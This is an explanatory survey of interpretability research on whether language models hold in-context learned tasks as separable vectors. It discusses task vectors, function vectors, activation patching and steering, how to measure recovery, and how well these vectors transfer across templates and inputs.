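# Whether language models store in-context learned tasks as separable modules that can be moved between input distributions

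## What it would mean for a learned task to be a movable module

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a capable model that receives "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" continues with "dirty", even though the prompt never mentions antonyms. The worked pairs are the demonstrations and "clean" is the query. A prompt with only the query, "clean →", is a zero-shot prompt.

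While the model processes those few words it must hold the antonym task somewhere, in some form. Perhaps it condenses the demonstrations into something that amounts to "give the opposite" and applies that to whatever query follows. Or perhaps it works more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new item directly with the stored examples, so that task and input never come apart. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, put the difference into one line. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's output. The task is separable if

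T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A computes a vector θ from the demonstrations without using the query, and f applies θ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this, since every layer has access to both.

If the equation holds even roughly, a researcher can extract θ from one prompt and insert it into another. Whether that makes θ a module depends on how different the second prompt can be and how much of the model's performance on the task θ accounts for there.

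### One prompt, followed through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. For simplicity, each word and each arrow here counts as one token. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream.

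Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. A feed-forward layer, often "MLP" in the literature, transforms the vector at a single position and has no access to the others. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

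with m_ℓ for the feed-forward output and a_{ℓj} for the output of head j. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that appears in both of these papers, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Its final state at the last token is therefore the starting vector plus 476 additions.

The model predicts the answer at the last arrow. Apart from position information, this arrow starts with the same vector as the other arrows. If its state later holds information about "clean" or about opposites, attention heads must have brought that information in, or the feed-forward layers must have computed it from what the heads brought. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has done the task correctly, "dirty" gets the highest probability.

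Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove one or insert one from elsewhere. However, the later layers at the last arrow can still attend directly to "cold" and "small", so a vector recorded there may be only one of several routes by which the task reaches the output.

### Overwriting a state and adding to one

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt, saving some internal activation, and putting it in place of the corresponding activation while the model runs on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these the source and the destination prompt. For antonyms the procedure might go like this:

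1. Run the model on "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" and save the residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer.
2. Run it on the bare prompt "clean →". At the same layer, replace the arrow's state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and look at the output.

The query changes between prompts so that the experiment can distinguish transferring a task from transferring an answer. If the source prompt also ended in "clean", the saved state might already contain "dirty", and the experiment would show only that an answer can be transferred. When the source prompt ends in "tall", an output of "short" would mean that the state carried an answer, while "dirty" would mean that it carried the task in a form that works on a new word. Hendel and colleagues use such a dummy query for this reason.

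What a patch can show depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the destination prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. They also warn that a patching result doesn't support claims about prompts outside the distribution tested. Successfully patching a task into one-word English queries therefore doesn't show that the task can be moved to other kinds of input.

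The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from an informative prompt into an uninformative one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Neither implies the other. For example, if two heads each carry the antonym task and either is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing because the other still works. The experiment above patches the saved state into a bare prompt, so success shows that the state is enough to produce antonyms there, but not how much the model relies on it when the demonstrations are present.

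Steering adds a vector and leaves the old state in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write it as

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Todd and colleagues add a vector built from head outputs (a function vector), whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite with a saved state (a task vector).

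The two operations can fail for different reasons. Overwriting erases everything accumulated at the arrow's position, including whatever the heads had already fetched about "clean", so the later layers have to fetch it again. It also imports the whole source state: the task, the comma-separated layout, and traces of "tall". Adding keeps the query information, but the old state still favours the model's original output, and the experimenter has to choose an α large enough to have an effect without swamping the rest of the state. If a task transfers under one operation but not the other, the difference may be due more to the operation than to the task.

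### Four tests of a module

"Module" has no settled meaning here. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, important to everyone and defined by nobody. It helps to split the word into things an experiment can check:

- Location: a researcher can point to the part that holds the task.
- Transfer: the part still works on inputs unlike those it came from.
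- Isolation: a researcher can change or remove the part without disturbing other abilities.
- Recombination: the part works together with other parts, so that an antonym part and a translation part jointly give French opposites.

All of these come in degrees, and it would be convenient if they came as a package. They don't.

A task can be located in a model's activations and still fail to transfer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders to identify the task from the residual stream at different tokens of a prompt. The decoders succeeded at tokens throughout the context, but when the researchers inserted states from those tokens into zero-shot prompts, only states from a few tokens, above all the colon just before the answer, reliably restored the task. Barez and colleagues make the more general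 point that finding where a computation happens does not by itself give control over it.

Part of a network can be isolated without being reusable on other inputs, as Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They trained small networks to compute both a + b and c + d modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. Then they froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. In a feed-forward network, the weights for a + b alone gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the other, which is chance. Removing them left accuracy on c + d at 94%. The removal test alone would suggest that these weights were an addition module, but they weren't a reusable one, because the network had learned the same operation separately for c + d.

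Transfer without isolation is easy to overlook because accuracy on the target task doesn't reveal it. A vector that makes the model produce antonyms from prompts without examples might also make it terser or worse at arithmetic, which would only show up if those behaviours were tested separately. Recombination can fail because two vectors that each work alone may compete when added together. Given "clean", the antonym vector could push the output towards "dirty" and the French translation vector towards "propre", when the correct answer is "sale", the French for "dirty".

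### Selecting a procedure and containing a mapping

Suppose the patch works and "clean →" now yields "dirty". The vector may only *select* the antonym task, triggering a computation already in the model's weights, without containing the antonym function itself. "Clean" and "dirty" very probably appeared as opposites many times in the model's training data, so the weights can produce the pair without getting the function from the vector. Todd and colleagues describe their own vectors this way, and compare them to function references in programming, which let a program call code stored elsewhere.

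A vector *contains* a task if it carries the mapping itself. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train small transformers on prompts whose demonstrations pair an input x, a list of six numbers, with the weighted sum w·x, where w is another list of six numbers. Because w is drawn anew for each prompt, the model's weights cannot have stored it. If a vector taken from the prompt lets the model answer accurately for new inputs without demonstrations, the vector must carry the six numbers in w or equivalent information.

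The same paper has a task where selecting a function would suffice. The rule is (a·x + b) mod 1000, with three possible values each for a and b. Training covers all nine resulting functions, so a vector only needs to indicate which one to apply.

Even with the freshly drawn w, the multiplying and summing happen in the model's weights, so a vector can contain only the particulars of a mapping, not the whole computation. Whether the vector contains those particulars or merely selects a procedure the model already has still matters for explaining transfer. If an antonym vector taken from English prompts also works on French words, and the vector merely selects, then the transfer is due to the model's antonym procedure accepting French input, not to the vector itself being portable. A selecting vector should also be useless for any task the model had not already learned in training.

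### How far the new input is from the old

An input distribution is the kind of input to which a model applies a task, defined by its words, template, answer format, language, modality and subject matter. Claims that a task "generalises" often don't specify which of these changed. Here is the antonym query in six new forms, roughly from the mildest change to the most severe. The template in the second row comes from Todd and colleagues.

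| What changes | What the model receives | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Query words | generous → | stingy |
| Template | When I think of the word "clean", it usually means | dirty |
| Answer format | Opposite of clean? (a) tidy (b) dirty (c) wet | b |
| Language | propre → | sale |
| Modality | a photograph of a spotless shirt, then → | dirty |
| Subject domain | benign, in a report on a tumour → | malignant |

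New query words are a very small change. Any vector that carried the task, as opposed to one answer, should handle them, so passing this row is a minimum requirement. The template row is harder than it looks because the sentence would normally continue with a definition, so a model that answers "dirty" is giving an unlikely continuation. In the answer-format row, the model has to output a letter, so a vector that works by raising the probability of words like "dirty" won't help.

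The order is a rough human judgement and may not match what is difficult for a model. "Benign" and "malignant" are a common pair in medical writing and may be easier for a model than the photograph. Changing the domain matters more for other tasks, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, where moving from films to vacuum cleaners changes most of the vocabulary and also what counts as praise.

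Some changes alter the task itself. If the query stays "clean" but the correct answer becomes "sale" (French for "dirty"), the model has to translate as well as find an opposite, so failure wouldn't show whether the antonym task can be moved. A better test is "propre → sale", where the query and answer are both French.

### The comparisons that a transfer claim needs

Hendel and colleagues, and Li and colleagues after them, compare three accuracies on the same queries. One comes from the zero-shot prompt as it stands (the baseline), one from the zero-shot prompt with the vector inserted, and one from the ordinary prompt with all its demonstrations (the ceiling). Yang and colleagues turn the comparison into a criterion: a task vector has formed if its performance is close to that of ordinary in-context learning and better than zero-shot. How close is close enough they leave open. Barez and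 colleagues give a measure of the distance covered:

recovery = (patched − baseline) / (full − baseline)

Some invented numbers show why the baseline matters. In both rows of this table the model scores 60% after the insertion.

| Invented example | Baseline | After insertion | Full demonstrations | Recovery | Vector from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the antonym | 5% | 60% | 90% | 65% | 6% |
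| Are these two words opposites, yes or no? | 50% | 60% | 90% | 25% | 58% |

The vector closes about two thirds of the gap in the open-ended task. In the yes-or-no task, it scores ten points above the 50% expected from guessing. With a hundred test queries, the standard error on a score of 50% is five points, so that gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

The last column makes the yes-or-no result look even worse. Any state saved after a few demonstrations carries information about layout as well as the task, such as that one short answer comes next. Inserting a vector from an unrelated task, such as country to capital, shows how much of the gain comes from layout information, which here is eight of the ten points. Hendel and colleagues also run a stricter test, in which they insert the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrates another, so the vector has to override the demonstrations.

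A low baseline can also mislead. "Clean →" alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be an antonym, so a model that knows the opposite will still score near zero. A jump from 5% to 60% is therefore good evidence that the vector changes what the model does, but weak evidence that it contains anything the weights lacked. Todd and colleagues also test prompts with shuffled answers ("hot → small, big → cold, clean →"), which preserve the format and vocabulary but destroy the relation. Without a vector, GPT-J averages 39% on these prompts and about 6% on bare queries across six tasks.

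The ceiling also depends on choices that a percentage doesn't show. In their main results, Todd and colleagues calculate percentages using only the queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the one listed, which they acknowledge is too strict for antonyms and translation. If the listed antonym of "clean" is "dirty", for example, "filthy" would be marked wrong. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

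Accuracy also ignores any effect too small to change the top answer. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. But a patch that damages the model brings all its scores closer together, and this can look like progress if the wrong answer had been far ahead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting a prompt can lead to different conclusions about a model.

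The recovery ratio becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If a model scored 85% with no help and 90% with demonstrations, a vector that lowered its accuracy to 60% would have a recovery of −5. The 60% accuracy after insertion, reported alone, would look the same as before.

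## Extracting a task and running it without its examples

In October 2023, two research groups working independently posted papers on the same day that reported extracting a task from a language model's activations. Most later work on moving tasks starts from either the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues patch in or the function vectors that Todd and colleagues add.

### Splitting the model at a layer

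The equation T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)) doesn't specify where in the network A stops and f begins. Hendel and colleagues propose splitting them by layer, which is about the simplest division a transformer allows. Their running example is the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". At the last arrow, the first L layers compute the task vector θ from the demonstrations, and the remaining layers apply it to the query.

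In an ordinary run, both halves can read the whole prompt. To keep θ independent of the query, the researchers use a dummy query, "Plum" in place of "Corn", and save the arrow's state after layer L. They also tried blocking attention to the query, which is more direct but performed poorly. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the model produces an unusual state at the arrow because, in training, it could always attend to the text just before an arrow.

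They run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the arrow's state at layer L with θ, so that the later layers can't attend to the demonstrations. Any token could replace the arrow, since the patch overwrites its state. Apart from position information, deleting the demonstrations is equivalent to blocking attention to them.

The researchers choose the layer L by trying different layers on a development set. The three LLaMA models they tested have 32, 40 and 60 layers, and performance peaks at a similar intermediate layer in all of them. One natural explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that in earlier layers the attention heads haven't yet brought the task to the arrow, while in later layers the state there already encodes an answer about plums. Li and colleagues replicated the patching result on the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and middle layers again gave the best results.

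### How much accuracy survives

The test covered 18 tasks in four groups: manipulating letters and lists, translating single words, changing word forms or giving antonyms, and recalling facts such as a country's capital. Every answer was a single token. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched run kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. The query alone, without a patch, reached only 10–20%.

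Individual results vary a lot around those averages. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA 13B, each with the recovery ratio from the previous section.

| Task (LLaMA 13B) | Bare query | With task vector | With demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to its -ing form | 0% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% | 97% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% | 90% |
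| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% | 74% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% | 64% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% | 62% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 18 tasks, this model averages 15% on bare queries, 79% with the vector and 87% with demonstrations, a recovery of about 90%. The main result therefore holds under the stricter measure, at least for this model.

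Some tasks already score high on the bare query, which leaves less room for improvement. LLaMA 13B picks the first item of a list 77% of the time with no instruction, so full recovery means a gain of 23 points. LLaMA 30B's three scores on the same task are 96%, 98% and 100%, so there is almost no gain to measure. Antonyms also start higher than one might expect. An adjective followed by an arrow is apparently enough for LLaMA 13B to give the opposite 19% of the time and for LLaMA 30B to do so 37% of the time.

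The worst results come from translation out of English in the smallest model. Pythia 2.8B translates English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy when it has demonstrations and 26% with the vector, a recovery of 24%. In the other direction the vector reaches 76%, against 82% with demonstrations, so the problem isn't Spanish or translation in general. A model trained mostly on English may answer in English by default, in which case the vector for translating into Spanish also has to overcome that default, but the paper doesn't explain the gap and LLaMA 13B doesn't show it. GPT-J has a similar gap between directions with letters. The vector for turning lowercase into uppercase works 94% of the time and the vector for the reverse 46%, though the model does both perfectly with demonstrations.

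Hendel and colleagues also checked that θ doesn't depend much on which examples produced it. They made 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. This is consistent with θ mostly encoding the task, but closeness alone doesn't show what the model does with θ.

### When the demonstrations disagree with the vector

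A bare prompt has no examples that could conflict with the inserted vector, so Hendel and colleagues also ran the stricter test mentioned earlier, in which the prompt demonstrates one task and the vector comes from another.

When the prompt demonstrates the next letter of the alphabet and the query is "c", the model should answer "d", and it is right on 92% of such prompts. The researchers then overwrite the model's representation of the last arrow with a vector from prompts that demonstrate uppercase, for which the right answer is "C". Accuracy on the uppercase task is then 77%. Accuracy on the inserted task is 78% when the prompt demonstrates picking the last item of a list and the vector comes from picking the first, and 95% when the prompt demonstrates the past tense and the vector comes from the -ing form.

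A model that gives the next letter 92% of the time can give the uppercase letter at most 8% of the time. The rise to 77% must come from information about the task, not the layout, because the layout is already in place and both tasks take the same inputs.

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on θ and largely ignores the demonstrations. That seems right for the layers after the patch, but the heads that build θ still depend on the demonstrations. A more careful reading is that the task has mostly been transferred to the last arrow by layer L, and the later layers don't use the demonstrations again.

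There are also only three pairs of tasks, and the published accuracies don't separate two kinds of failure. In the uppercase case, 23% of the answers were wrong. If most of those were next letters, the demonstrations were still influencing the output, but if most were something else, the patch had damaged the run.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

A saved state contains everything the model has accumulated at one position, so a successful patch shows only that the task is somewhere in a few thousand numbers (4,096 in GPT-J). Todd and colleagues wanted to know which components put it there. They first averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts, which gave them something close to a task vector, and added that average to bare queries at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a better vector, they examined attention heads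 one at a time, because only attention heads move information between tokens.

The procedure has five steps. Write a_{ℓj}(p) for the output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt p.

1. **Average each head's output on good prompts.** For task t, collect a set P_t of prompts with ten correct demonstrations that the model answers correctly (they used 100 per task), and compute

   ā_{ℓj}^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ_{p∈P_t} a_{ℓj}(p)

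2. **Make prompts that hide the task.** Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". Call such a prompt p̃.

3. **Restore one head.** Run the model on p̃, but replace the output of a single head with its average from step 1. The causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

   CIE(a_{ℓj} | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_{ℓj} := ā_{ℓj}^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

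   where f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after the prompt p̃.

4. **Average the effect.** Take the mean of the CIE over the shuffled prompts for each task, then over tasks. This is the head's average indirect effect, or AIE. For GPT-J the researchers used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks.

5. **Add up the best heads.** Take the set H of heads with the highest AIE and sum their average outputs for the task:

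   v_t = Σ_{(ℓ,j)∈H} ā_{ℓj}^t

The result v_t is the function vector. To use it, the researchers add it to the last token's state at one layer, so that h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + v_t.

Suppose, for example, that GPT-J gives "dirty" a probability of 10% on the shuffled prompt above, and 15% when one head's output is replaced with its average over antonym prompts. That head's CIE on this prompt is 0.05. For comparison, the highest AIE of any head is roughly 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. No single head carries the task by itself, and the function vector uses ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

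Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that testing heads one at a time ignores how they depend on each other. If two heads are interchangeable, restoring either one may give most of the benefit, and if two heads are useful only together, neither will score well. The ten chosen heads are therefore a workable set but not necessarily the best one.

The same ten heads are used for every task. The antonym and country-to-capital vectors differ because the heads' average output differs between the two tasks. The procedure therefore finds heads that carry information about whichever task the prompt demonstrates, rather than a part of the network dedicated to antonyms.

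### What the heads read

In GPT-J, the ten heads are mostly in early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations ("cold", "small") and less to the inputs. This resembles how induction heads behave: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. But only three of the ten also behave like induction heads on random repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also treats the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

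Neither of the 2023 papers explains how several demonstrations combine into one vector. A later experiment gives a fairly simple answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked with a function vector from each individual prompt. They also restricted the last token's attention so that it could read only one demonstration and the query, which gave a smaller vector v_i for each demonstration. They then fitted the full vector as

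v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_nv_n

with weights that depend on the position of a demonstration and stay fixed across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 is identical). It also kept most of the real vector's effect when they added it to bare queries.

The vector depends on more than the weights, because the demonstrations also influence each other before the heads read them. Some demonstrations fit more than one task. For example, one whose answer is identical to its input could belong to a copying task or to a task that changes certain letters. Wang and colleagues found that the heads give more attention to demonstrations that resolve this ambiguity, and that the preference gets stronger when the model can compare demonstrations with one another.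 The vector is close to a weighted vote among the demonstrations, in which the informative ones count for more.

### What the function vector adds to a bare query

Todd and colleagues report their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raises accuracy on queries without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B.

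These figures count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% means that the vector recovers a bit more than half of what GPT-J can do with examples. Without this filter, GPT-J's accuracy dropped slightly on a few tasks and stayed about the same on the rest. The scoring is also lenient because only the first token of an answer has to be correct, so "pub" would count as "publicité".

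As with the task vectors, the averages combine very different results across tasks. In related runs on GPT-J, the vector reached 83% for capitals and 20% for the past tense. It had almost no effect on four other tasks: making the first letter of a word lowercase, matching athletes to their sports, finding synonyms, and judging whether a film review is positive.

On prompts with shuffled answers, the function vector raises GPT-J's score from 39.1% to 90.8%. This 52-point gain is almost the same as the gain on bare queries, but the final score is far higher. The function vector alone therefore doesn't seem to supply all the information about format and vocabulary that a shuffled prompt keeps.

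The two constructions may differ most here, because a function vector keeps only the average output of ten heads over many prompts, not the whole state. When Todd and colleagues added an average of the whole state at layer 9, GPT-J reached only 9.5% on bare queries. Hendel and colleagues got 68% on antonyms from the same model by overwriting its state with a single whole state. The word lists, layers and prompt formats also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. Still, it suggests that a whole state works well when it replaces the model's existing state but poorly when it is added to it.

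Todd and colleagues summed heads from different layers and added the total at a single layer. To check this choice, they instead added each head's average output at its own layer. This worked about as well overall, although it did better on the past-tense task and worse on the French one.

### New templates and ordinary sentences

The function vectors came from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. Todd and colleagues tested whether the vectors depend on this format by trying 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …" and "x: … f(x): …". In these formats, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on queries without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%.

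The average has a standard deviation of 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 on the original template. If that spread comes mainly from the templates, some would have scored near 25% and others near 55%. So the vector isn't tied to "Q:" and "A:", but how well it works depends a good deal on what replaces them. Larger tests have since examined the effect of wording more closely.

Ordinary sentences are a bigger change in input. GPT-J completes 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the antonym vector added, it writes "finite". The table covers two tasks, and each cell gives GPT-J's accuracy (how often the wanted word appeared) before and after adding the vector.

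| Sentence | Antonym | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% → 55.2% | 0.0% → 51.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% → 67.7% | 0.1% → 41.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% → 61.1% | 0.0% → 19.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% → 52.7% | 0.3% → 44.2% |

The last row is the most striking for antonyms because the sentence is explicitly about synonyms. With the vector, GPT-J writes that "erroneous" is a synonym for "correct".

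These numbers are not directly comparable with those for bare queries, because the researchers added the vector again at every token the model generated and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. Both choices raise the score, and they may explain why the past-tense vector scored 67% in one of these sentences but only 20% on bare queries.

The vector can also change more than the word being translated. After translating "link" as "lien", GPT-J wrote the rest of the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector captures more than the word-by-word task in the demonstrations. This is a problem for modularity, because the intended change was a single French word. The experiments don't measure such side effects systematically, so they don't settle whether the vector passes the isolation test.

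Todd and colleagues suggest that a vector from a list of word pairs works in a sentence because the model uses a similar representation of the task when it writes ordinary text. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found some direct support for this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They analyzed task vectors in Gemma 1 2B with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split an activation into a few parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. One feature in the antonym vector is also active in ordinary text, on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite. In prompts made of word pairs, features of this kind are active almost entirely on the arrows.

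That fits the idea that the vector selects a procedure. If the model already has an internal signal for "an opposite comes next", which it needs for reading and writing English, the demonstrations would only have to activate it.

### Why the effect fades in late layers

A function vector works best when added in the early or middle layers. Its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through GPT-J and after roughly layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and is almost zero close to the output.

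The antonym vector needs the layers between the ninth and the last to have its effect. If it worked by directly raising the scores of certain words, it could do so just as well from the last layer, because anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computations in the layers in between, and that adding it late fails because the components that would respond have already run.

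They have a second argument, which needs no experiment. Suppose that a fixed vector v turned each word's embedding (the vector that represents it) into that of its opposite. Then

big + v = small, and small + v = big.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v = 0 and "big" would be its own antonym. No constant shift between words can do the task, yet a constant function vector gets GPT-J to produce antonyms in both directions. The same reasoning applies to the days of the week. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J answers "Sunday" with "Monday" instead of repeating "Sunday".

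Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a vector by gradient descent to produce correct answers on queries without demonstrations, instead of extracting one from demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, these trained vectors gave higher accuracy than both kinds of extracted vector at every layer. Their accuracy also fell with depth, but they still had some effect in late layers where extracted vectors fail. So the model can use an added vector at any depth. The failure of extracted vectors in late layers would make sense if their form suits the middle layers.

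They also found that the layers after the insertion change the vector in a largely linear way. Those layers rotate a vector inserted early towards the directions that raise the scores of relevant answers, and mostly rescale one inserted late. Todd and colleagues had read the late drop as a sign of nonlinear computation, but a vector that still needs rotating would also fail if it were inserted after the layers that rotate it. The drop shows that later layers have to process the vector, but not that the processing is nonlinear. The argument about opposites is better evidence for nonlinearity.

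### Why the top words can't rebuild the vector

One can multiply a vector directly by the output matrix and see which words score highest. For some tasks, these words clearly match the task. GPT-J's country-to-capital function vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and its plural vector gives plural nouns. The antonym vector is less clear, giving words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector gives nonsense. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors gave similarly mixed results. In LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gives words that include "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task gives "in", "and" and single letters.

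These lists suggest a simpler explanation, that the vector for capitals may simply make all capitals more likely, and the model then picks the one that best fits the query. To test this, Todd and colleagues took the 100 words that each function vector made most likely and used optimisation to find a new vector that reproduced their relative probabilities almost exactly. They then added the new vector to bare queries in place of the original, and repeated the test using the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

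| Task (GPT-J, bare queries) | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 words has almost no effect. Matching the relative scores of 100 words leaves much of a 4,096-number vector undetermined, and the middle layers evidently respond to the part that was left out. Decoding shows what the vector would do if it went straight to the output, but it passes through the middle layers first.

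Capitals are the exception. The top words recover more than half of the accuracy, so the deflationary explanation may be partly right. The version rebuilt from all words does worse, which is hard to explain, but both figures vary by more than 15 points between runs. Even for capitals, the vector does something more specific than promoting a category. When the query is South Africa, it raises the log probability of the first part of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. For Syria, it raises "Damascus" more than any other word. The vector doesn't contain these pairs in any obvious form, and the same vector is used for every country, so the lookup must happen in the model's own layers.

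Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports that function vectors steer newer models even when the correct answer can't be decoded at any intermediate layer.

### How far the two experiments go

The two papers make a good case for location, one of the four tests of a module. By the middle layers, the last token's state holds enough information about the task to replace the demonstrations, and a small share of the attention heads supplies much of that information. But this locates only the signal that specifies the task. The layers that carry out the task, for example by turning "South Africa" into "Pretoria", are elsewhere, and neither paper isolates them.

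The evidence for transfer is more limited. The vectors work on new query words, and function vectors also work in new templates and some ordinary sentences, though performance drops by an amount that varies by task. In a preliminary test, Todd and colleagues added and subtracted function vectors, with mixed results. But the main tests use tasks whose answers are usually one word and whose relations very probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks may need more than one vector, and that answers longer than one token have yet to be tested.

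## Changing the wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompt is one of the milder changes to an input because the query and the right answer stay the same. Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked in 20 new templates, though the results varied widely. In April 2026, Nadaf published a much larger test on newer models.

### Moving vectors between 4,032 pairs of templates

Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates include "The opposite of clean is", "antonym(clean) =" and "What is the antonym of clean?". A vector extracted from one template can be inserted into prompts that use any of the other seven, which gives 56 directed pairs per task and 672 per model. The six models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, for a total of 4,032 pairs.

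The paper calls these function vectors, but Nadaf builds them without searching for attention heads. For task t, template k and layer ℓ,

v_{t,k,ℓ} = (mean of h_ℓ with demonstrations) − (mean of h_ℓ without demonstrations)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last token. Each mean covers 15 prompts. Both sets use the same 15 queries in the same template, but one set puts five demonstrations in front of each query. The subtraction removes much of what the query and the template contribute, and leaves what the demonstrations add.

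To test a vector, Nadaf adds αv to the last token of a prompt without demonstrations, tries many layers and values of α from 0.5 to 5, and reports the best accuracy. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Base. The last column is the recovery ratio for vectors from other templates.

| Task | No vector | Vector from same template | Vector from other templates | Five demonstrations | Recovery |
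|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 88% | 102% |
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 76% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 84% | 73% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 49% | 73% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 96% | 64% |
| Write in capitals | 7% | 41.3% | 34.8% | 86% | 35% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% | 86% | 32% |
| Synonym | 20% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 58% | 31% |
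| First letter | 17% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 26% | n/a |

Changing the template reduces performance very little for most tasks. Performance on antonyms improves slightly, and the largest drop is 17.6 points, for English-to-Spanish translation. Averaged over tasks, the drop is between 2 and 6 points, depending on the model. Vectors also worked about as well when moved between styles, such as from a question to something like program code, as when used within one style.

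The first-letter row has no recovery figure because the vector scores higher than the demonstrations. The scoring method may explain the vector's higher score. An output counts as correct if it contains the target string, apparently regardless of case, so a model that repeated "apple" would be marked correct when the answer was "A".

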